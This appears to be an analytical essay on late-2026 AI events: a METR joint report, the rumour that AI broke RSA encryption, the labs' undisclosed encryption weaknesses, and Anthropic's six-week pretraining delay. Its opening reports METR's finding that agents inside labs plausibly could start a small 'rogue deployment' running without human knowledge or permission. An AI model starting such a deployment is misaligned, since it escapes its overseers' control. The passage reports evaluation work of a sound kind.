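
METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for a joint report. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company which private information could become public. It then wrote the joint report, which none of the companies had the right to approve.

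METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded in its joint report that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down. METR expected this to become substantially easier in the following months.

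METR could test the models itself for the four-company report, so its findings depended less on the companies' own measurements. That report can also reveal a danger that several companies share. For the acceleration assessment, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews but could examine the company's research in much more detail, which makes that assessment better for checking a single company's claims.

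A company taking part in the four-company report could leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its private information. Outsiders know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its results. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

METR tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. Now that the first four names are public, a company that drops out will be easier to notice. METR could make the next report more informative by naming every company it invites and every company that withdraws.

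## The November 2026 rumour that AI had broken encryption

In the last week of November 2026, people online claimed that an AI company had secretly found a way to break RSA, a form of encryption that protects banking, websites and much other internet traffic. Outsiders had no evaluator's report, documents or official comment to help them judge the claim. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about a different kind of encryption, and many observers concluded that the rumour had been about only that work. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had also found weaknesses in encryption that people use now.

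### RSA and lattice-based encryption

RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is very hard. In a toy version, the owner of a key picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the owner the secret number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The owner keeps the 7 private, but anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate it.

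RSA-2048, the common version of RSA encryption, uses a 617-digit product of two primes. An Anthropic engineer had recently used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, but by coordinating computers, not by finding a new method, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Factoring a 617-digit number is far beyond the best published methods.

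The rumour was that a lab could factor numbers in "polynomial time", which computer scientists also call "factoring in P". The work would grow only as a fixed power of the number's length. If that power were three, doubling the length would multiply the work by eight. Such a method can still be too slow to use if the power is high or each step takes a long time.

A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one. To prepare for one, the US standards agency NIST has chosen "post-quantum" replacements for RSA. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

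The underlying puzzle is easier to picture as algebra. Someone picks a few hundred secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, a computer could solve them almost at once. But the errors pile up during the calculation and ruin the answer, and nobody knows a fast way round this. To keep the keys short, the NIST standards use a pattern to generate many equations from one. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice, and some had long worried that an attacker could exploit the pattern.

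### How the rumour grew

On 25 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work for OpenAI, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. He based this on several sources he considered reliable. He was only passing on talk when he mentioned, in a comment on his blog, "many, many rumors that one or both labs are sitting on Factoring in P" (later reported in Pearl, 2026, *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*).

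Other people soon merged the two. On 26 November, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that Aaronson had said a lab might have found a way to factor large numbers quickly on ordinary computers. The article also named six AI-generated Google papers as a likely source of the rumour. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers only proved how long an existing method takes.

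On 27 November, Aaronson tried to calm things down by writing that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems", according to America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a draft fact-checking page. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) went further than his statement. Three days later, he wrote that he still could not entirely dismiss the rumours of something worse.

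The story spread widely over the weekend of 28 and 29 November. *The Guardian* covered the rumours and noted that no company had confirmed them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, told customers that it had seen no "specific, actionable information" about an immediate practical threat. Elon Musk replied to a post about a lab cracking RSA-2048, saying he had "heard this from a few people".

Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed 21 members, most of them academics, and a "forthcoming statement" on an unnamed subject. Weis said on Sunday that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant his post as a hint. Anthropic did not reply to questions from the news site CyberScoop (Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

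On Monday 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told Reuters that its cryptographers were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would give no assessment until they had finished (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). The headline of Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) presented this statement as a warning that RSA might have been cracked, though the agency had given no such warning.

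More precise reports appeared the same day. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, and *Wired* suggested that it concerned lattices, not RSA (Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote that he had obtained a copy of the result. He called it "very significant" but said that it did not concern RSA and that the RSA rumour was "silly to begin with" (quoted in Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

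Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers who knew about the work in advance, had posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another user, Michael DeBono, had two AI models guess titles until one produced the same hash. A hash can conceal a long bug report because nobody could guess the text word for word, but it does little to conceal a title that follows the conventions of its field. Anthropic released the papers later that day.

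### What the four papers contained

One of the four papers describes a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. An unreleased version of Claude found the results. Anthropic said that the papers "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems".

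The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but much more slowly than exponential time. Suppose the best attack on a lattice of size *n* took 2^*n* steps. Doubling *n* from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the work from 2^1,000 to 2^2,000 steps. If the attack instead took *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the same change would raise the work only from about 2^99 to 2^120 steps. Designers who had expected larger lattices to be far safer would get much less protection than they planned for.

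That applies to very large lattices. At the sizes in use, the new attack is far worse than the old ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number 302 digits long, would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Stronger versions of these standards also use more lattice components of the same size, while the new attack gains its advantage as each component gets larger.

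The papers were therefore a long way from the rumour:

| | The rumour | The main paper |
|---|---|---|
| System attacked | RSA | Structured lattices |
| Computer needed | An ordinary one | A large quantum computer, which nobody has |
| Use against current keys | Practical | Hopelessly slow |

Experts still disagreed about how much the result mattered. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advised people who already use the standards to "do nothing" for now. CIRG wanted organisations to keep moving to the new standards but choose the highest security level they could, and urged NIST to approve more alternatives. Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist and CIRG member, called it "uncomfortable, largely new territory for cryptography".

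Aaronson was more worried in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). He thought cryptographers could no longer regard the structured problems as hard for quantum computers, and noted that people often improve slow algorithms. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST did not accept longer keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

Most online reaction was simpler. The betting site Polymarket called the breakthrough a "nothingburger", and Pearl adopted the word for his headline.

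### The weaknesses the companies had not published

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

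A careful reader could have worked out that day that the NSA did not mean the lattice papers. Anthropic had just said those papers had no consequences for present systems. The government was also urging people to adopt NIST's new standards, including the ones the main paper attacks. The government would not have responded to an attack on ML-KEM by telling everyone to switch to ML-KEM sooner, so the NSA must have known about something else.

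Other people with inside knowledge soon said the same. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common form of encryption. British officials confirmed that someone had made an undisclosed discovery, but saw no immediate threat.

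On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. They said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

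In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing the subject with the government since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, he wrote, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The factoring rumour remains unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence that any lab can read RSA traffic. But Kobeissi was too quick to call it silly. He had seen one result, which was unrelated to RSA, and he could not infer from it what else the labs had found.

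The companies' conduct suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They would have had to do this eventually, so the only extra burden is hurrying, but a company that thought the weaknesses trivial would have little reason to take it on.

### Whom Anthropic told and why it stayed silent

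Anthropic shared the lattice results with several future CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Hoskinson also knew about them, and a US government source described them to *New Scientist* before they came out. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported the more serious weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

There was a good reason to let experts check the lattice papers first. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed an even faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. For eight days, people wondered whether the new standards were still secure, until two researchers each found an error that Chen could not fix. If Anthropic had published a similar mistake, organisations might have delayed replacing RSA for no reason.

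The same episode can support the opposite view, because Chen's readers found the mistake in public and in less time than Anthropic's chosen reviewers took to finish their work. But those reviewers also estimated what the attack would cost in practice, so Anthropic's papers and a calm independent assessment could appear on the same day.

Aaronson could not understand why Anthropic did not release the papers once the rumours had started, since they posed no imminent threat. His complaint is reasonable. By 27 November, the company could have announced, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, that it would soon publish theoretical work on lattices, that outside cryptographers were checking it, and that nobody needed to change anything yet.

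A denial would probably not have ended the speculation about RSA. Reporters would have asked whether Anthropic had found anything else, and the company could not truthfully have said no. If a company denies every false rumour and goes quiet only when one is close to the truth, people can infer the truth from its silence. Intelligence agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything. Anthropic has not said whether it reasoned the same way, but such a policy would explain why it did not deny even the wilder claims.

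The case for withholding the methods behind the more serious weaknesses is much stronger. An attacker who learned those methods might be able to use them, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. According to VandeHei, officials also feared that China could steal the work, and they asked the companies to pause it. He could not establish whether all the companies had done so.

Hiding that the weaknesses existed is harder to defend. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce it without giving details, so that everyone has time to switch. The companies and the government eventually did roughly that, but if VandeHei's dates are right, they took several months, during which most organisations had no special reason to hurry. One objection to an earlier announcement is that foreign researchers would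 have learned from it which problems were worth attacking. Another is that the companies did not have a practical attack, so Yu's rule may not quite have applied.

Anthropic's statement on 30 November is the most questionable part. It was true of the four papers, but people were asking at the time whether AI had endangered encryption in general, and many took the statement as an answer to that question. The company almost certainly knew about the other weaknesses by then. Its promise that the papers had no consequences for current security may have made the NSA's warning two days later harder to believe.

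### What research on rumours suggests

In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour about a subject depends on its importance multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so a rumour should die if either falls to zero. Encryption matters to almost everyone who has a bank account, and the companies were saying nothing, so the rule predicts a lot of rumour. Under this rule, a company could reduce the rumour by making the facts less ambiguous, since it cannot make encryption less important.

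Later psychologists found the rule too simple. Ralph Rosnow argued in *Inside Rumor* (1991) that it had little experimental support and left out emotion. He argued that people also pass on rumours because they are anxious or believe them. Importance can also be hard to separate from the rumour. Many people who had never thought about factoring began to care about it that weekend because others were discussing it.

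Allport and Postman also ran experiments in which one person described a picture to another, who described it to a third, and so on. Most details soon disappeared. But the participants could not go back and ask questions, whereas in real life people often do. Tamotsu Shibutani, in *Improvised News* (1966), saw rumour as a way for people to work out together what is happening when official news is missing.

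Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia concluded in *Rumor Psychology* (2007) that workplace rumours are often accurate, particularly when people have time to discuss them, care about being right, and know someone who can check. Anxiety makes accuracy less likely.

Both kinds of rumour were circulating in November. Cryptographers knew one another, had reputations to protect and could ask colleagues who had read the papers. Their public statements about the lattice result were mostly right. People on social media had no such colleagues to ask, and many repeated a claim about RSA as confidently as cryptographers had discussed the lattice result. Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of the early talk came from a misreading of Aaronson (Zvi 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Some of it may instead have been a garbled leak about the unpublished weaknesses. Outsiders still cannot tell which,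 and Aaronson could not trace the rumours he had heard.

The story's wide spread was a poor guide to whether it was true. For *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter. Each chain began with one tweet and spread a claim that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed. False claims were 70% more likely to be reposted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The researchers suspected this was partly because false claims were more novel.

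*Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, 2021) compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and nearly all the differences in speed, depth and breadth disappeared. False claims seem to be more contagious but otherwise spread in much the same way as true ones, although many people had taken the original data to mean that falsehood spreads in its own distinctive way. So nobody could have used the shape of the RSA rumour's spread to tell whether it was true. The original data also covered only claims that fact-checkers could settle, and nobody outside the labs and the government could settle this one.

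Repetition can make a claim feel better supported than it is. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, people attended three sessions, two weeks apart, and rated how likely various statements were to be true. For statements that appeared every time, the average rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 out of 7, although nobody had given any evidence for them. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007) that hearing one person repeat an opinion can also make people think more of the group shares it.

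By 30 November, someone following the news could have seen the RSA claim in a financial report, a post by Musk, a statement from a German agency and many headlines. These sources relied on one another, so their number was almost no evidence that the claim was true, even though it would have felt like confirmation. Musk was repeating what others had told him, and the agency was investigating because of the rumour.

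### The Q* rumour of 2023

OpenAI had been the subject of a similar rumour three years earlier. On 22 November 2023, just after Altman's return, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and *The Verge* quoted a source who denied that the board had received it. Some people at OpenAI connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild.

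Altman soon largely confirmed that the project existed by declining to comment on "that unfortunate leak". In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry and was using it to improve its models' reasoning. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and reporters identified it as the result of the project.

People who repeated the Q* rumour were therefore right that OpenAI had an important unpublished project, and right about its field. They had little evidence that it was an immediate danger or had caused Altman's dismissal, and the later testimony counts against the second claim. Sceptics who laughed at school mathematics were also mistaken, because reasoning models improved so quickly that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. That proof was one reason the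 encryption rumour seemed believable.

In both cases, the rumour was more reliable about the existence and subject of secret work than about what it could do. Someone who overhears a colleague can easily pick up a project's name or field, but usually needs to see the results to judge how powerful it is.

### Which clues deserved attention

Some of the evidence available in the last days of November was good, and much of it was almost worthless:

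| Clue | How much it should have counted |
|---|---|
| Aaronson was "virtually certain" the labs had unpublished results | A lot: he knew the field, trusted his sources and had a reputation to lose |
| Aaronson had heard rumours about factoring | A little: he could not say where they came from |
| 21 cryptographers formed a group and promised a statement | A fair amount that something existed, but little about what it was |
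| Reuters and Kobeissi pointed to post-quantum encryption | A lot about the coming papers, nothing about other results |
| Musk had heard it "from a few people" | Almost nothing: he named nobody and added no details |
| Germany's agency was reviewing the claim | Almost nothing: it would do so whether or not the claim was true |
| Anthropic did not comment | Little: it had reasons to stay quiet either way |

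Anthropic's share price on 30 November was no help either, since the company announced a delay in training its next model that day.

On 28 November, America 2.0 gave a "low" rating to the claim that someone had broken RSA. It promised to change the rating only on proof, such as a published method or a statement from a lab. This is a sensible way to track what the public can verify, but a poor estimate of probability, because the rating would stay low even if the labs and the NSA already had proof in private.

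The most common mistake after 30 November was to assume that the first explanation to appear for the rumours ruled out any other. Suppose an outsider had originally thought there was a 50% chance that the labs had a theoretical result like the lattice papers and, independently, a 20% chance that they knew of a weakness in current encryption. In 1,000 such cases, the labs would have at least one of these in 600. If rumours started in 80% of those 600 cases, and in 10% of the other 400 through misunderstandings alone, there would be 520 cases with rumours. The labs would know of a weakness in current encryption in 160 of those 520, or 31%.

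In 400 of the 1,000 cases, the labs would have a theoretical result and rumours would be circulating. In 80 of those 400, or 20%, the labs would also know of a weakness in current encryption. When the lattice papers came out, the outsider should therefore have returned to their original estimate of 20%, not dropped to zero. The estimate should have stayed somewhat higher if labs with two secrets would cause more talk than labs with one. The outsider should then have raised it sharply on 2 December, when the NSA referred to systems "currently in use", three days before the companies confirmed the weakness.

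## Anthropic's delay in training its next model

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several other voluntary steps:

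- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.
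- It had paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic delayed the training mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

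Some coverage conflated two of these decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay as a pause in releasing the model, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the separate pause in general releases. A pause in releases loses sales as soon as a model is ready to sell, while a delay in pretraining loses none for months but can leave the company behind its rivals later.

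### What outsiders can check

| Claim | Now | Later | Only insiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | The wording | The actual start date, if an evaluator confirms it | When training would otherwise have begun |
| Better security and alignment | Very little | Risk reports and outside security tests | Whether the work required a delay |
| Staff moves | A few public job profiles | Whether people stay in their new roles | What they would otherwise have been doing |
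| 14-day wait | The wording | A dated record held by an auditor | How staff use a model in the meantime |
| No incident | The wording | Official disclosures, lawsuits, whistleblowers | What happened inside the company |

The original start date matters most, because nobody can measure a delay without it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a deception. This is somewhat reassuring, because the pretraining staff must know the schedule and an employee of a listed company can report a misleading statement to the SEC. But an employee might see nothing to report if the run had been officially scheduled for November and everyone already expected it to be late.

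A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January must have started on or after 20 November. If training was due earlier in November, the delay is longer than six weeks. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided on the delay "recently". The exact date of the decision would be of little use to a rival, but it would show whether Anthropic had already decided when it sold shares to the public.

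Amodei's denial that there had been an incident also leaves other explanations open. He ruled out incidents and "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred", but his statement would still be true if a worrying test result, a government request or a sensitive discovery had prompted the delay. The unpublished encryption weaknesses were such a discovery, and would be a good reason to improve security before training a stronger model. No public evidence connects them to the delay. A journalist could ask Amodei whether any government requested the delay.

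### What the delay cost Anthropic

The delay is a costly signal only if Anthropic had its chips, data and methods ready in November and could have started on time.

Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, supports the general point that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

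The delay hurts Anthropic less than losing six weeks would. Its research continues, and its chips can run experiments or serve customers in the meantime. The company would have wanted some of this work anyway, because better security also protects trade secrets and a better-aligned model is a better product. It would also have wanted to replace outside software with its own code, a plan that Deutscher (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* as part of the effort to make the weights harder to steal.

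The staff moves may set Anthropic back more than the delay because they have no end date. The effect depends on the size of the teams that lost people. Taking 100 researchers from a group of 300 would seriously slow its work, but taking them from a group of 3,000 might not. Anthropic could publish the proportion of researchers moved without naming anyone.

Together, these steps are moderate evidence that Anthropic was sincere. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the delay without moving its model-builders. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the staff moves and for the delay itself.

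### How six weeks can become three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will make very little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. Its computer model suggests that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of two to three days later, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

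Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between one company and the next. Lifland estimates how much later AI reaches a given level of danger, which depends on the progress of research as a whole. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have and apply the improvements when they train the new one. They mainly lose six weeks of the extra speed the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6% faster, they lose about 6% of 42 days, or 2.5 days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but this calculation shows why delaying one model by six weeks can delay research by only a few days.

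Both figures can therefore be right. A rival could release a better model during those six weeks and win over Anthropic's customers, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei's comparison is more useful for judging his motive, because it concerns what the company could lose, while Lifland's better shows how much time the decision gives everyone else to prepare.

Neither figure measures the benefit of improving security before the new weights exist. If the extra security work prevented a theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities.

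### The 14-day wait

The shorter waiting period could have a larger effect because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model. The estimates below assume that it keeps doing so throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
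| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The last figure comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so all three figures for the wait assume more than it has committed to.

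The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and low estimates help its case that voluntary steps are too weak. But Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it would be good practice for longer waits.

Anthropic's steps also look small by Amodei's own standard. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as hoping for "even an extra year or two". Thirty-seven days is about a tenth of a year, and three days is less than 1% of a year. But he called the 14-day wait "a first small step", and he wants the law to require a much longer one.

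Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic keeps this promise. The company decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. It also has to separate capabilities research from safety research, although the same code may help with both. Less than three weeks before Amodei's announcement, annawang (2026) proposed a partial solution in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor would then know the earliest date on which other uses were allowed, without receiving the weights. Someone would still have to check the company's computers to make sure nobody had used the model for anything else before that date.

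### Why the share price does not reveal the motive

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei's announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. This rise is not evidence for a cynic's claim that the delay was good publicity or an admirer's claim that investors reward caution.

Other news may also have moved share prices. Rumours that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption had circulated all weekend, but investors could not trade on them until Monday morning. During the day, news outlets published more precise reports about the discovery, and OpenAI announced its own slowdown. The rise at the opening is the best available guide to the essay's effect, but it also includes the effect of two days of rumours. The later rise could reflect almost anything that happened on Monday.

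The shares were also volatile before Amodei published anything. ABC News' figures imply that they closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that they had fallen below their $83 offer price during the previous week. They must therefore have gained more than 10% within a few days, before investors knew about the delay. Another 7% was not unusual for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks.

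Even if the essay had caused the whole rise, investors might have welcomed it because they thought a six-week delay would cost little, customers would trust a cautious company more, or new laws would suit Anthropic better than its rivals. None of these reasons depends on why Amodei made the decision. A fall in the price would not have shown that he was sincere either, since executives can misjudge a publicity campaign.

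If investors had expected the delay to do serious harm to the business, the share price should have fallen, so its rise is weak evidence that the delay cost little. To judge the motive, outsiders need to know what Anthropic's leaders expected beforehand. A board paper forecasting lost revenue would be much better evidence of that than any change in the share price that day.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

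Anthropic had good reason to want to look cautious. A few days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that on the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI safety. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

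Coxon's resignation is reasonable evidence that he was worried, because he gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was unsafe, since other employees who knew as much chose to stay, also for reasons of their own. In its statement, the coalition judged the company as a whole, and its members may all have relied on the same public information.

The Center for AI Safety is linked to Anthropic's competitor xAI through Dan Hendrycks. But the center's president is suing xAI, so it would be hard to dismiss the statement as a favour to that company.

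All of this criticism came within weeks of the delay. Anthropic may have wanted to repair its reputation, or the critics may have persuaded its leaders that they were moving too fast. Outsiders would probably see the same announcement either way.

In his essay, Amodei replied to the broader criticism. He accepted that Anthropic had made many mistakes, but wrote that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. He thinks that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for a safety practice to tell the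 companies they turned down, because those companies then become more interested in that practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that this strategy also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices Anthropic is promoting are far from adequate. On Amodei's claim about past sacrifices, he wrote that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions "in ways that are not obvious". This is a useful warning about the delay, because a government request or a late shipment of chips could produce the same announcement as a free choice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had argued in October that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

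Many critics accept that the delay is real but object that it is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement because the US lead over China is far shorter than that.

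RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic with a rough calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The conclusion follows if those numbers are right and Anthropic would otherwise stay ahead. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop. The argument also has little bearing on a six-week delay, which probably would have had little effect on who was ahead.

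### OpenAI's slowdown

According to Deutscher, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. They also called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability level. OpenAI had reportedly paused some training and testing earlier in the year, as its Astra model approached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

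Outsiders should apply the same tests to OpenAI as to Anthropic. They need to know when each company had planned to train its model, how long it waited and whether anything else caused the delay. Anthropic gave a minimum length for its delay and named the months, which makes its claim easier to disprove. OpenAI's earlier pause had a more specific trigger, since the company's framework defines the Critical level, but outsiders could not see how much work had stopped.

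Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down at the same time, which would be stronger evidence of serious danger if they had decided separately. Both had discovered weaknesses in encryption, had been talking to the same officials, and expected politicians to consider new rules for AI. OpenAI may also have been responding to Anthropic.

OpenAI's decision also affects how much Anthropic gave up. If both companies wait about six weeks, neither loses ground to the other, and they mainly lose some of their lead over everyone else. Amodei's argument about the close race is strongest if Anthropic chose to wait before it knew what OpenAI would do. If the two had discussed it, or if Anthropic had heard that OpenAI was delayed anyway, Anthropic sacrificed less. The decision might still have been good, since a joint slowdown gives neither company a reason to rush.

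### What to look for by February 2027

By the end of February, outsiders should know whether Anthropic has started pretraining or extended the delay. They may also have evidence on several other points:

| Question | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could training have started in November? | An evaluator confirms that the chips and data were ready | Documents show that the run was already late |
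| What changed by January? | Anthropic states its security and alignment standards, and an outsider confirms that it met them | It starts training without explaining what improved |
| What did the chips do? | They ran mostly safety work or smaller experiments | They trained another large model |
| Did the staff moves last? | People remain in their new jobs | Many return to building models once training starts |
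| Did Anthropic observe the 14-day wait? | An auditor holds dated records | Anthropic exempts a clearly stronger model |
| Was there an incident? | Evaluators with access to the records find none | A breach from before 30 November comes to light |

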